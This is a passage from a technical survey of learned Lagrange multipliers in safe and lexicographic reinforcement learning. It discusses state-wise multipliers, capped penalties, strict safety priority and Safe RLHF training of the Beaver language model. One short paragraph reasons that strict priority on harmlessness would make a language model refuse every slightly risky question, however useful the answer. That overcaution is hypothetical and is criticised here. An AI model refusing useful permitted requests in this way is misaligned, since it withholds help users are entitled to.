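| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 148 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 22,026 |

Normalization therefore limits the size of the policy update, but the penalty for a violation can still grow without limit relative to the reward. For one constraint, it has the same effect as Stooke and colleagues' division by 1 + λ. In the experiment with the impossible constraint, normalization kept both the multipliers and the critic's error bounded. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, a softmax weight never reaches zero, so even a constraint the agent meets easily keeps some penalty.

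### The bootstrap constraint

The reward gets even less weight when several constraints are unmet. If five constraints all have z = 5, each gets a weight of about 0.2 and the reward gets 0.0013. In the Arena, after 3 million steps of training, agents given any one of the five constraints could meet it and still reach the goal. Agents given all five at once learned to meet them but still failed at the task, even after 10 million steps.

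Roy and colleagues therefore made success a constraint as well, requiring the agent to reach its goal in at least 99 percent of episodes. This constraint has its own multiplier, λ_{K+1}, which rises while the success rate is below 99 percent. With this constraint added, the agents met all five limits and reached the goal.

A success signal arrives only at the goal, whereas the ordinary reward also includes small amounts for getting closer. In the bootstrap version, the success multiplier therefore also strengthens the ordinary reward, whose weight becomes

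max(λ₀, λ_{K+1})

If the success constraint and the five limits all have z = 5, this raises the reward's weight from about 0.001 to 0.17. Agents trained this way learned the task much faster. They also met four limits and an 80 percent success target in OpenWorld, a larger map with buildings, uneven terrain and jump-pads, but training there took up to 50 million steps.

Roy and colleagues present the bootstrap constraint as a way to make progress on the task without softening the other constraints, which works only if the agent can meet all the constraints together. Suppose it can't reach the goal in 99 percent of episodes without spending more than 1 percent of its time in lava. The multipliers for lava and success then both keep rising, and their relative weight depends on how fast each one rises, so safety has no priority over success. A lower success target avoids the conflict, and Roy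 and colleagues note that a lax one still helps the agent get started on the task.

### Searching for fixed weights

Roy and colleagues also tested whether a designer could find suitable fixed penalties by trial and error. They tried seven values for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for 3 million steps with each combination.

| Requirements | Combinations tried | Result |
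|---|---|---|
| Look at the marker 90% of the time | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at the task |
| The same, and avoid lava 99% of the time | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well at the task |
| The same, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time | 343 | None met all three and did well at the task |

The last search took about a billion time steps, roughly 100 times as many as one run with five learned multipliers. But the grid was coarse, with seven values per penalty, and better weights may lie between its points. The comparison also favours the learned multipliers, because they too failed at the task until Roy and colleagues added the success constraint, and the grid search had no equivalent bonus for success. The comparison is stronger evidence that searching by hand becomes impractical than that fixed weights can't work.

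### What a cap on the multiplier does

A designer can also stop the growth by capping λ at some value Λ, as the code for the language model Beaver does. For any given policy, the value of λ between 0 and Λ that minimizes the Lagrangian is 0 if the policy is under budget and Λ if it is over. The capped problem is therefore to maximize

J_R(π) − Λ max(0, J_C(π) − d)

Λ caps the penalty for each unit by which the agent violates the constraint. If Λ is above λ*, the cap doesn't change the solution, a fact that *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses in a proof.

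If the cap Λ is too low, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty and lead the agent to violate the constraint, as happened with the delivery robot when the cap was 20. In an invented example, the best policy within the lava budget reaches the goal, which is worth 1, in 60 percent of episodes. A shortcut always reaches the goal but raises the time spent in lava from 1 to 6 percent. It adds 0.4 to the reward and 0.05 to the excess cost, or 8 units of reward per unit of excess cost. A cap of 5 limits the penalty to 0.25, so the agent takes the shortcut, whereas a cap of 10 lets the penalty reach 0.5, which is enough to keep the agent within the budget.

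When no policy can meet the budget, λ rises to its cap, Λ, and stays there, and training continues as if the designer had fixed the penalty weight at Λ. If λ ends training at the cap, the cap may be too low or the budget may be impossible to meet.

Raising the cap on λ doesn't always help. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) describes a controller trained for a hybrid vehicle. The target was for the battery to finish 99 percent of its 3,605-step trips with its charge between 54.8 and 55.2 percent. λ stayed near its cap of 350, and the controller succeeded on an average of 75.4 percent of trips late in training. In a comparison on one random seed, the success rate was 39.8 percent at a λ of 100, 79.7 percent at 350 and 49.2 percent at 1,000. Rownak and colleagues attribute the fall at 1,000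 to the noise that such a large penalty at the end of the trip adds to the gradient.

The update rule also keeps λ high. It raises λ whenever any of 48 simulated trips misses the target range and lowers it only when all 48 succeed. If trips succeed independently at a rate of 75.4 percent, all 48 succeed about once in a million updates. Even at the target rate of 99 percent, 38 percent of updates would raise λ.

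*Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) allows for budgets that are impossible to meet, for example because a product manager guessed the threshold. Its method adjusts the multiplier's learning rate during training, so that the agent trades reward against violations when it can't satisfy a constraint. In tests on four simulated bodies, with both feasible and infeasible budgets, the method balanced reward and violations better than a standard learned multiplier or fixed weights.

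If the agent cannot meet the constraint, a lower learning rate makes λ grow more slowly but doesn't stop it, so the penalty for a violation depends on when training ends. Calian and colleagues' method picks the learning rate that reduces the critic's prediction error, a criterion they chose because it worked best in their experiments. But prediction error doesn't measure how much harm a violation does, so a designer who uses the method gives up direct control over the size of the penalty.

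### A separate multiplier for every state

A budget may be feasible on average but impossible to meet from some starting points. A car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so braking can't prevent a collision with an obstacle 30 metres ahead. A single multiplier applies the same penalty weight to this collision as to one caused by braking too late.

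Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, therefore train a second neural network that outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state s, such as a particular combination of speed and distance. The limit applies to V_C(s), the future cost to expect when starting from s. The policy maximizes the average over starting states of

V_R(s) − λ(s)(V_C(s) − d)

where V_R(s) is the expected future reward. Ma and colleagues interpret the multiplier as follows:

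| λ(s) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Zero | The policy is safely within the limit from this state |
| Positive and finite | The policy is exactly at the limit |
| Infinite | No policy can meet the limit from this state |

The last row follows from applying the argument about the game agent to a single state. If every policy exceeds the limit from state s, each update raises λ(s). The paper's proof relies only on the excess always being positive, but λ(s) could then level off, because ever smaller increases can add up to a finite total. For λ(s) to grow without bound, the excess has to stay above some fixed δ > 0. The proof also treats each λ(s) as a separate number. In a neural network, all states share the same parameters, so updates for other states can hold λ(s) down.

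The network does not output an infinite λ(s), so Ma and colleagues label a state infeasible when λ(s) exceeds 2. They base this threshold on the ratio between the average sizes of the reward and cost gradients, a rough estimate of the normal trade-off between reward and safety. In one test, moving blocks surrounded a Safety Gym robot and λ(s) rose above 2. The robot turned away and waited, and λ(s) fell once the blocks had moved. λ(s) could also exceed 2 in a feasible state where staying safe means giving up an unusual amount of reward, so a high value suggests that a state is infeasible but does not prove it.

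The method made dangerous episodes much rarer. In the Safety Gym tests, an episode counted as dangerous if the robot took unsafe actions on more than 10 percent of its time steps.

| Task and method | Return | Unsafe actions | Dangerous episodes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton, Feasible Actor-Critic | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| PointButton, TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
| PointButton, PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
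| CarGoal, Feasible Actor-Critic | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| CarGoal, TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| CarGoal, PPO-Lagrangian | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

A single multiplier that holds the average near 10 percent will leave about half the episodes above that level. The state-wise method also averaged much lower, about 6 percent. A single multiplier with a budget of 6 percent would have been a fairer comparison, since it would also produce fewer dangerous episodes.

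The extra safety reduced the return in these tests, although the paper offers a proof that the best state-wise policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy under an average limit. The proof requires every starting state to be feasible. In that case, any policy that meets the limit from each state also meets it on average, so the state-wise rule leaves fewer policies to choose from, and its best reward can be no higher than the best reward under the average limit.

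### Slow learning and infeasible states

A state can look infeasible just because the policy hasn't yet learned to handle it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of methods that calculate which states a system can keep safe, describes a remedy in which the critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier network slowest. λ(s) then reflects whether any policy during training has made the state safe, and depends less on the current policy's mistakes. But if no policy has done so yet, a feasible state still looks infeasible.

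Ma and colleagues also slow the multiplier network's training. In the Safety Gym tasks, they update it once for every three policy updates, and they start training it only when the expected cost nears its limit. This made training more stable, but they list oscillation among the remaining problems.

### Why penalties spread to safe states

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a multiplier network oscillates more than a single multiplier. Raising λ at one state means changing parameters that also affect the network's output at similar states. After a small gradient step, the change at a state y is approximately

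Δλ(y) ≈ α × average over x of (V_C(x) − d) × ∇λ(x)·∇λ(y)

where x runs over the states in the training batch and ∇λ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The dot product measures how strongly an update at x affects the output at y.

Suppose a batch contains a dangerous state that exceeds its limit by 5 and a nearby safe state that is 1 below its limit. Let the dot product be 1 for each state with itself and 0.8 between the two. The safe state's penalty then changes in proportion to 5 × 0.8 − 1 × 1 = 3, so it rises even though the state is safe. If the dangerous state is infeasible, its excess never goes away and keeps pushing up the safe state's penalty.

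The penalty can also disappear at a hazard. Once the policy has learned to avoid the hazard, the training data contain fewer visits to it. Updates at safe states then lower the network's output over the whole area, including at the hazard, and the policy may return there.

### Fitting the multipliers to a target

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, ALaM, adds the quadratic penalty of an augmented Lagrangian, so that the policy responds to a violation before λ has caught up. It also changes how the network learns its multipliers. For each state in a batch, ALaM calculates a target

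max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

where F(x) is the expected future cost minus its limit and ρ is the strength of the quadratic penalty. It then trains the network to match these targets by minimizing the squared error.

Where the target is above zero, the squared-error gradient at the current λ is −2ρF(x)∇λ(x). The first training step therefore moves the network in the same direction as ordinary gradient ascent and spreads penalties in the same way. Later steps reduce this spread, provided the targets stay fixed. In the two-state example, if the safe state starts with λ = 0, its target is also 0. After the first step raises its λ, the next steps pull it back toward zero. ALaM takes five training steps in each round.

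Belouadah and colleagues warn that augmented Lagrangian methods use the same ρ to correct the policy and to raise the multiplier, which can make λ grow aggressively and oscillate. ALaM raises ρ by 1 percent whenever overall violations are too large, but never above 5. The cap limits how fast λ can rise at a given level of violation, but not how high.

Zhang and colleagues compared ALaM with seven other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five random seeds for each. ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost. They also rebuilt Ma and colleagues' design with the same underlying learning algorithm, and it oscillated strongly. When they separately replaced ALaM's target-fitting step with ordinary gradient ascent, oscillation increased and both return and safety worsened. This supports the explanation that shared parameters are part of the problem.

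ALaM's learned multipliers also made physical sense. As a simulated robot moved faster, the penalties rose around obstacles, because the robot needed more distance to brake, and fell inside them, because it would leave sooner. At high speeds, the rebuilt version of Ma and colleagues' network gave almost every position a high penalty.

The convergence proof assumes that the network can represent any multiplier function exactly, and that expected reward is concave in the policy and cost is convex. It also implicitly assumes that finite optimal multipliers exist. An infeasible state violates this assumption. F(x) is always positive there, so the target keeps rising.

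The original problem allows no future cost. Since costs can't be negative, λ(x) could never fall under that limit. The experiments instead allow an expected discounted cost of up to 0.1. With γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen stays below this limit only if it is at least 230 steps away, so the limit is still very strict.

### A fixed penalty that beat a learned one

*FAWAC* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compares a multiplier network with a much simpler rule in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour instead of trying out actions. One version, FAWAC-M, learns a multiplier between 0 and 20 for each state. The other, FAWAC-P, uses a penalty weight of 20 when the expected cost from a state reaches its limit and 0 otherwise.

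The tests covered six robot tasks, each with three cost limits and three random seeds. Costs are fractions of the limit, so any value below 1 is safe.

| Task | Learned multiplier: reward / cost | Fixed penalty: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.29 / 0.76 | 0.21 / 0.06 |
| CarRun | 0.99 / 0.42 | 0.98 / 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.47 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.00 |
| BallCircle | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.71 / 0.78 |
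| CarCircle | 0.43 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.12 |
| DroneCircle | 0.29 / 0.05 | 0.44 / 0.02 |
| Average | 0.50 / 0.22 | 0.59 / 0.17 |

Koirala and colleagues call it surprising that the fixed penalty earned more reward than the learned multiplier. On BallCircle, it did so partly by using more of the allowed cost, but on DroneCircle it earned more at a lower cost. One likely reason is that the fixed penalty switches off as soon as the expected cost falls below the limit, while a learned multiplier first has to fall from its earlier value.

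Exact multiplier values also matter less in this method than in most. The policy imitates recorded actions with weights proportional to

exp((A_R − νA_C)/2)

where A_R and A_C measure how much more reward and cost an action brings than the policy's average, and ν is the multiplier. With ν = 20, an action with 0.5 more cost than average loses over 99 percent of its weight, so raising ν further would change little. The policy also has to stay close to the recorded behaviour, which limits how far it can swing. An agent that collects its own data might benefit more from a learned multiplier.

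Koirala and colleagues also tested datasets from which they had removed 90 percent of the low-cost trajectories, leaving mostly rewarding but unsafe ones. For these datasets they treated every state as infeasible and dropped reward from the formula, which made the weights proportional to exp(−A_C/2). Plain imitation of the data had an average reward of 0.71 and a cost of 2.71, far above the limit. The cost-only version had a reward of 0.56 and a cost of 0.46. It still earned some reward because the recorded behaviour was already good at the tasks. Cost alone determined the weights, as it would with an infinite multiplier, but no multiplier had to grow during training.

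## Agents trained to put safety strictly first

A designer who doesn't know how low the cost can go may set a budget that no policy can meet, or one far looser than necessary. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both mistakes by having the agent find the lowest cost first. The agent then maximizes reward while keeping its cost at that level, within a small tolerance. This method gives safety strict priority but still uses a learned multiplier.

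### A discovered level instead of a chosen budget

In a made-up example, a company sends the same cleaning robot to an office and a crowded clinic, with a budget of 3 expected collisions per shift.

| Building | Way of cleaning | Rooms cleaned | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Slow, with pauses | 7 | 1 |
| Office | Slow | 10 | 1 |
| Office | Fast | 16 | 3 |
| Clinic | Slow | 8 | 4 |
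| Clinic | Fast | 14 | 9 |

In the office, the budget lets the robot clean fast, which causes three times as many collisions as cleaning slowly. Under strict priority, it cleans slowly. It doesn't pause, because it would clean three fewer rooms without preventing any more collisions. In the clinic, no policy meets the budget, so an ordinary multiplier would rise without limit. Strict priority still selects slow cleaning, with 4 collisions.

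Skalse and colleagues call strict priority qualitatively different from maximizing reward under a constraint. Their method requires no prior knowledge of how safe an agent can be in its environment, but it loses reward. In the office, the robot gives up 6 rooms to avoid two collisions, and it would give up the same 6 rooms to avoid a hundredth of a collision. Strict priority also sets no upper limit on harm, so the robot keeps working in the clinic, where a designer enforcing such a limit might have withdrawn it.

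### The algorithm

The method can rank any number of objectives, but one cost and one reward are enough to show how it works. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters. The agent first lowers its expected cost, J_C, and the algorithm records the level at which the cost stops falling, ĉ. The agent then maximizes expected reward, J_R, subject to

J_C(θ) ≤ ĉ + τ

where τ is the tolerance. The Lagrangian is

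L(θ, λ) = J_R(θ) − λ(J_C(θ) − ĉ − τ)

and the two updates are

θ ← θ + η_R(∇J_R − λ∇J_C)

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − ĉ − τ))

where η_R and α are learning rates. These are the usual updates for a learned multiplier, with a budget of ĉ + τ that the algorithm has measured.

Training on one objective at a time can be slow, so Skalse and colleagues run all the updates together. The policy keeps lowering its cost at its own learning rate, η_C, while it learns to earn reward. Its combined update is

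θ ← θ + η_R∇J_R − (η_C + λη_R)∇J_C

The learning rates preserve the order of priority. The critics learn fastest, followed by the policy's steps on cost, its steps on reward, and finally the multiplier. The ratio of each rate to the one before it must shrink to zero, and each rate must also meet Tessler and colleagues' conditions on sums. The ratio of the tolerance τ to the reward rate η_R must also go to zero. After k updates, for example, the rates could be k^−0.6 for the critics, k^−0.7 for cost, k^−0.9 for reward and 1/k for the multiplier, with τ = 1/k.

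The paper's algorithm doesn't match its proof. The proof assumes that the multiplier λ changes more slowly than the reward steps, but the algorithm switches to a new rate each time an objective converges, which makes λ faster than those steps while the agent is learning to earn reward.

In the combined update, a unit of cost counts λ + η_C/η_R times as much as a unit of reward. With the example rates, η_C/η_R is k^0.2, which grows without limit even if λ stays at zero. Fast cleaning in the office adds 3 rooms per extra collision, so after 243 updates the learning rates alone are enough to favour slow cleaning. Strict priority therefore comes from both the learning rates and the multiplier. The ratio grows slowly, though, and is still only about 16 after a million updates. If a task gives more reward than that per unit of cost, λ has to make up the difference.

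### Why the constraint needs a tolerance

With τ = 0, no policy has any slack, so the bound on the optimal multiplier λ* fails. A positive τ gives every lowest-cost policy a slack of τ. The bound then becomes

λ* ≤ (range of J_R) / τ

where the range is the difference between the highest and lowest expected reward. In the office the range is 16 − 7 = 9 rooms, so the bound is 90 for a tolerance of 0.1 and 900 for a tolerance of 0.01. It gets looser as the constraint gets closer to strict priority.

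The bound is a worst case. λ* may be much smaller, depending on how fast the best attainable reward rises with cost. In the office, mixing slow and fast cleaning makes that reward rise at a constant rate of 3 rooms per collision. λ* is therefore 3 for any tolerance τ between 0 and 2, and at τ = 0 every λ of 3 or more is optimal.

The same is true of any problem with finitely many states and actions. The plot of best reward against cost consists of straight edges, and the edge that starts at the lowest cost has a finite slope. Any fixed penalty above that slope gives safety strict priority, but the designer has to know the slope.

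This can be impossible when the plot is curved. Suppose the robot can choose any speed x from 0 to 1, earning a reward of x and causing x² collisions on average. The lowest cost is 0, and the best reward at cost c is √c. The slope is 1/(2√c), so the optimal multiplier for a cost limit of τ is 1/(2√τ).

| Tolerance τ | Optimal multiplier λ* | Bound on λ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 10,000 |
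| 0 | No finite value | No finite value |

For any finite λ above one half, the robot's best speed is 1/(2λ), which is more than zero. Every finite penalty therefore leaves some risk of collision, and only an infinite one would stop the robot.

The tolerance τ also deals with estimation errors. Another family of algorithms from Skalse and colleagues estimates each action's value on each objective. The agent discards any action whose estimated value on the top objective is more than τ below the best, then uses the next objective to choose among the rest. With τ = 0, small estimation errors would break nearly every tie, and the next objective would rarely affect the choice.

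If τ is too large, worse actions pass the test. The proof of exact strict priority requires τ to be below the smallest difference between the values of any two actions, which a designer usually can't know in advance. For larger tolerances, the paper proves that the eventual loss on the top objective is at most τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the agent may lose up to 1 unit of total discounted reward on that objective. A similar bound holds for the next objective, but not for any below it.

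### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The theorem for the multiplier method applies to learning algorithms that converge to a local or global optimum, within some error, when they have a single objective. With ranked objectives, the multiplier version of such an algorithm converges to a policy that is locally or globally optimal under strict priority, again within some error. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, a policy that is twice continuously differentiable in its parameters, the same form of training objective at every level, and critics that converge when the policy is held fixed.

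Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to two algorithms. Lexicographic A2C builds on advantage actor-critic, a standard method. It has a local guarantee for problems with finitely many states and actions, if every policy can get from any state to any other and each critic is a linear function of independent features. Lexicographic PPO has a global guarantee, which requires two-layer networks and critics that can represent the true values exactly. Its error vanishes only as the networks become infinitely wide.

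A local guarantee is weak protection. If the agent gets stuck while lowering its cost, ĉ is the cost where it got stuck, and the constraint then holds the policy to that level.

The proof also assumes that if no single objective has misleading local optima, their weighted sum has none either. This is false in general, because two functions with one peak each can add up to a function with two peaks. The assumption does hold when all the objectives share a discount factor, because the penalized objective is then an ordinary expected reward and the guarantee for a single objective covers it.

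The proof has a more serious gap when the network cannot represent every policy. It bounds the resulting error using a term that contains the multiplier for a slightly stricter constraint. Once τ is small enough, no policy the network can represent meets that stricter constraint, so the multiplier is infinite and the proof no longer bounds the error.

### Tests against agents with chosen budgets

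Skalse and colleagues compared their agents with three others that had chosen limits. Tessler and colleagues' algorithm had to keep expected cost within a budget. An algorithm called AproPO had to keep both reward and cost within set ranges, and another had to keep cost under the limit with a probability of at least 95 percent. Each algorithm ran ten times on each of three tasks:

- **CartSafe:** the agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. The cost limit was 10.
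- **GridNav:** the agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares, and a random push moves it at one step in ten. The cost limit was 5.
- **Intersection:** the agent drives a car through dense traffic and incurs a cost of 1 per collision. The cost limit was 1.

The best result for strict priority came on GridNav, where lexicographic A2C and PPO earned the most reward and were about as safe as Tessler and colleagues' algorithm and the algorithm with the probability limit. The agent that chose actions by estimated value was the safest, but it mostly stayed near the start and earned no reward.

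On CartSafe, lexicographic A2C and PPO kept the cart in the safe region but earned less reward than the other safe agents. The other agents could be expected to earn more because they were allowed to incur a cost of up to 10, but Skalse and colleagues note that a policy can earn a high reward in this task without ever leaving the safe region. The two lexicographic agents had therefore not found the best of the safe policies.

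On Intersection, every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random. The lexicographic agents still learned to earn more reward, which Skalse and colleagues describe as failing gracefully. This is worrying for a safety constraint, because an agent that hasn't learned to avoid collisions records a high ĉ, treats it as the attainable level and goes on to learn to cross the junction. If the designer chose a budget instead, cost would stay above it and λ would keep rising, which would at least alert the designer to the problem.

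### Ranked thresholds

In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) study a softer rule. The designer ranks the objectives and sets a threshold for each one except the last. Improvement beyond an objective's threshold doesn't count. This is threshold priority with the constraints ranked, and the ranking matters only when the agent can't meet all of them at once.

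A designer could solve such a problem as a series of CMDPs, adding one constraint at a time in order of importance until the problem becomes infeasible. With K objectives, this takes up to about K rounds of training, or fewer with a binary search. Knowing when to stop is difficult because a rising multiplier doesn't prove that a budget can't be met.

Earlier work instead added ranked thresholds to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the best. Tercan and Prabhu show that this approach can fail in a simple maze where the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles.

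If the goal is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, the move that reaches the goal has a value of 10, the move before it 9, and the one before that 8.1. With a threshold of 10, only the final move meets the threshold, so everywhere else the agent heads for the goal and ignores the bad tiles. A threshold of 8 can be worse. When the agent is two moves from the goal and a bad tile is in the way, moving ahead has a value of 9 and waiting one turn has a value of 8.1. Both meet the threshold, and waiting avoids the tile, so the agent waits on every turn and never reaches the goal.

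Tercan and Prabhu's own method changes the policy's gradient and needs no multiplier. Once the important objectives have met their thresholds, the method removes from the next objective's gradient whatever would undo them. In its simplest form, with one cost and one reward, the policy moves in the direction

∇J_R − μ∇J_C, where μ = max(0, ∇J_R·∇J_C / ‖∇J_C‖²)

The coefficient μ plays the role of λ, but the algorithm recalculates it from scratch at every update, so it can't build up from past violations. The resulting step leaves the cost unchanged to a first approximation. A step of finite length can still raise the cost where the cost function curves upward, so Tercan and Prabhu tilt the direction slightly toward lower cost.

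The method worked in both kinds of maze, but not reliably. In 7 of 10 runs, it produced a policy that succeeded in 90 percent of episodes when avoiding bad tiles came first, but it did so in only 4 of 10 when reaching the goal came first. On a task with six objectives, the method needed a suitable tilt. Without any tilt it failed, as did Q-learning with thresholds.

### When the multiplier starts too late

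*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a projection method and compares it with lexicographic PPO and with Tercan and Prabhu's method. The agent had to stay on a square map, avoid a large obstacle and reach a goal behind it, in that order of priority. Two variants added another goal with lower priority. Each method trained for a million steps with ten random seeds.

The table gives the average obstacle penalty, where 0 means no collisions, followed by the return from the more important goal.

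| Method | One goal | Two goals | Two goals, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic PPO | −20 / 740 | −10 / 753 | −10 / 785 |
| Tercan and Prabhu | −19 / 714 | 0 / 631 | 0 / 603 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0 / 427 | 0 / 587 | 0 / 591 |

Lexicographic PPO had the highest return from the goal in all three tasks but failed to avoid the obstacle in all three, the reverse of what should happen when safety comes strictly first. With one goal, its return was 313 higher than that of Qiu and colleagues' method, and its penalties were 20 higher. If those were the only two policies available, λ would have to exceed about 16 for the safe one to score higher.

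Qiu and colleagues blame sensitivity to the multiplier's settings, but their training curves also suggest a more specific cause. The obstacle penalty reached zero early in training, and the goal then became the main target. An agent that hasn't yet gone near the obstacle has no collisions, so its cost can look fully optimized before it has learned to avoid anything. When it later heads for the goal, the multiplier has to rise from a low value while the policy is already learning the shortcut.

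Qiu and colleagues address this by picking a priority level at random for each update, improving the objective at that level and protecting only those above it. The agent therefore keeps practising obstacle avoidance throughout training. Without this step, an agent trained with their own method also hit the obstacle in the one-goal task, with an average penalty of −12. Since they were testing a rival's method, lexicographic PPO might have done better with other settings. The results are stronger evidence that it is hard to tune than that it can't work.

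### A return to chosen budgets

In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply ranked objectives to learning from recorded data. Their method first trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions that led to low cost. It then trains the same network for reward, with a learned multiplier to stop it from forgetting what it learned about safety. They object that Skalse and colleagues' conditions on the learning rates complicate and slow training, so they use constant rates instead.

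In Yang and colleagues' method, a policy counts as safe if its cost is below a chosen budget. They describe the order as strict, but this is threshold priority, and the results reflect that. The next table compares the method with LSPC-O, an earlier method that trains separate models for safety and reward. Costs in the table are fractions of the budget.

| Tasks | LexiSafe: reward / cost | LSPC-O: reward / cost |
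|---|---|---|
| Five speed-limit tasks | 0.79 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.15 |
| Seven running and circling tasks | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.23 |

On the speed-limit tasks, LexiSafe earned 0.02 more reward than LSPC-O but had more than four times the safety cost. Yang and colleagues rate LexiSafe's result as better because both methods stayed within the budget. If safety came strictly first, LSPC-O would be better on both sets of tasks.

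LexiSafe's multiplier also lacks the usual feedback. Its update compares the budget with a cost estimate that comes from a batch of recorded data and doesn't depend on the policy being trained. As a result, λ keeps rising if the recorded behaviour is over budget, however safe the new policy has become, and falls to zero if the recorded behaviour is under budget, even if the new policy is unsafe.

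In a driving simulator, Yang and colleagues ranked a limit on crashes above a limit on speeding, and both above reward, then swapped the order of the two limits. In both cases, training met the higher-ranked limit first. They compared this with fixed weights of 1 on speeding and 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 on crashes. Raising the crash weight did not reliably reduce crashes. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight should give strict priority, but only if training finds the best policy for that weight. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings may not find that policy.

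*Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, Bu and colleagues, 2025) studies simpler problems, in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. Yang and colleagues credit it with the first bound on how much data an agent needs to learn ranked objectives in such problems. The bound is proportional to d²T⁴/ε², where d is the number of features, T the length of an episode and ε the permitted error. Halving the permitted error therefore quadruples the bound, and doubling the episode length multiplies it by sixteen.

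*SPA* (2025) ranks harmlessness above helpfulness for language models, but calls fully optimizing harmlessness first infeasible. It approximates this order by training on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Strict priority could also be undesirable. If refusing always carries the least risk of harm, a model under strict priority would refuse every question whose answer carried even slightly more risk, however useful the answer.

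## Beaver, the language model trained with Safe RLHF

A designer who wants a language model to stay useful may limit its harm instead of minimizing it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) enforced such a limit with a learned multiplier. Training started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters that gave harmful answers to about half of the paper's test prompts. Three rounds of training produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

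Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Safe RLHF uses two scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm.

### From labels to a reward and a cost

Annotators first label each answer as safe or harmful. A safe answer must pose no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. The annotators then rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply can rank higher for helpfulness while a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared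 with 61.7 percent when they gave a single overall ranking.

The reward model gives each answer a score R. Training fits the scores so that the probability of annotators finding answer A more helpful than answer B is

σ(R_A − R_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

A lead of 1 gives a probability of 73 percent, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3 percent. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. A cost, however, needs a fixed zero because a budget limits its actual value.

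The cost model therefore learns from the safety labels as well as the rankings. For a pair in which answer A is more harmful than answer B, it minimizes

−log σ(C_A − C_B) − log σ(s_A C_A) − log σ(s_B C_B)

where s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the two answers in the right order. The other terms push harmful answers above zero and safe answers below it. The cost is then roughly the log-odds that an answer is harmful: a cost of 3 corresponds to a probability of 95 percent, and a cost of −3 to 5 percent.

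When Dai and colleagues used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost instead, training reduced harm much less. A cost learned from rankings alone would have no meaningful zero, so the multiplier's updates could not depend on whether the model had become safe enough.

The multiplier responds to the cost model's estimates of harm, which contain errors. In the third round, the cost model put 85.9 percent of test answers on the correct side of zero. Random errors largely cancel in an average, but a consistent bias shifts the effective budget. If the cost model scores every answer 1 too low, a budget of 0 allows a true average cost of up to 1.

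### How the scores train the language model

The language model answers a batch of prompts, the two scoring models rate the answers, and PPO adjusts the language model to raise R − λC. As in Stooke and colleagues' method, the algorithm divides this objective by 1 + λ to keep the updates from growing.

Training also includes a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its response probabilities away from those of a reference model. The reference is the model as it stood at the start of the round. Dai and colleagues subtract half of this penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost. With K for the size of the departure and β for the strength of the penalty, the objective becomes

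(R − (β/2)K − λ(C + (β/2)K)) / (1 + λ) = (R − λC)/(1 + λ) − (β/2)K

All three rounds used β = 0.1, so the KL penalty always has a strength of 0.05. The weight on reward shrinks as λ rises, so the KL penalty grows relative to reward, from 0.1 per unit of reward at λ = 1 to 0.3 at λ = 5. A higher multiplier therefore penalizes harm more and also keeps the model closer to its reference.

The KL penalty adds the curvature that the original two-answer problem lacked. In that problem, a penalty of strength 0.1 adds a curvature of 0.625 at p = 0.2, which is enough for small, continuous updates to settle instead of circling. Another training term trains the model to keep imitating Alpaca's instruction data, which helps it retain its general abilities.

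### From every answer to an average

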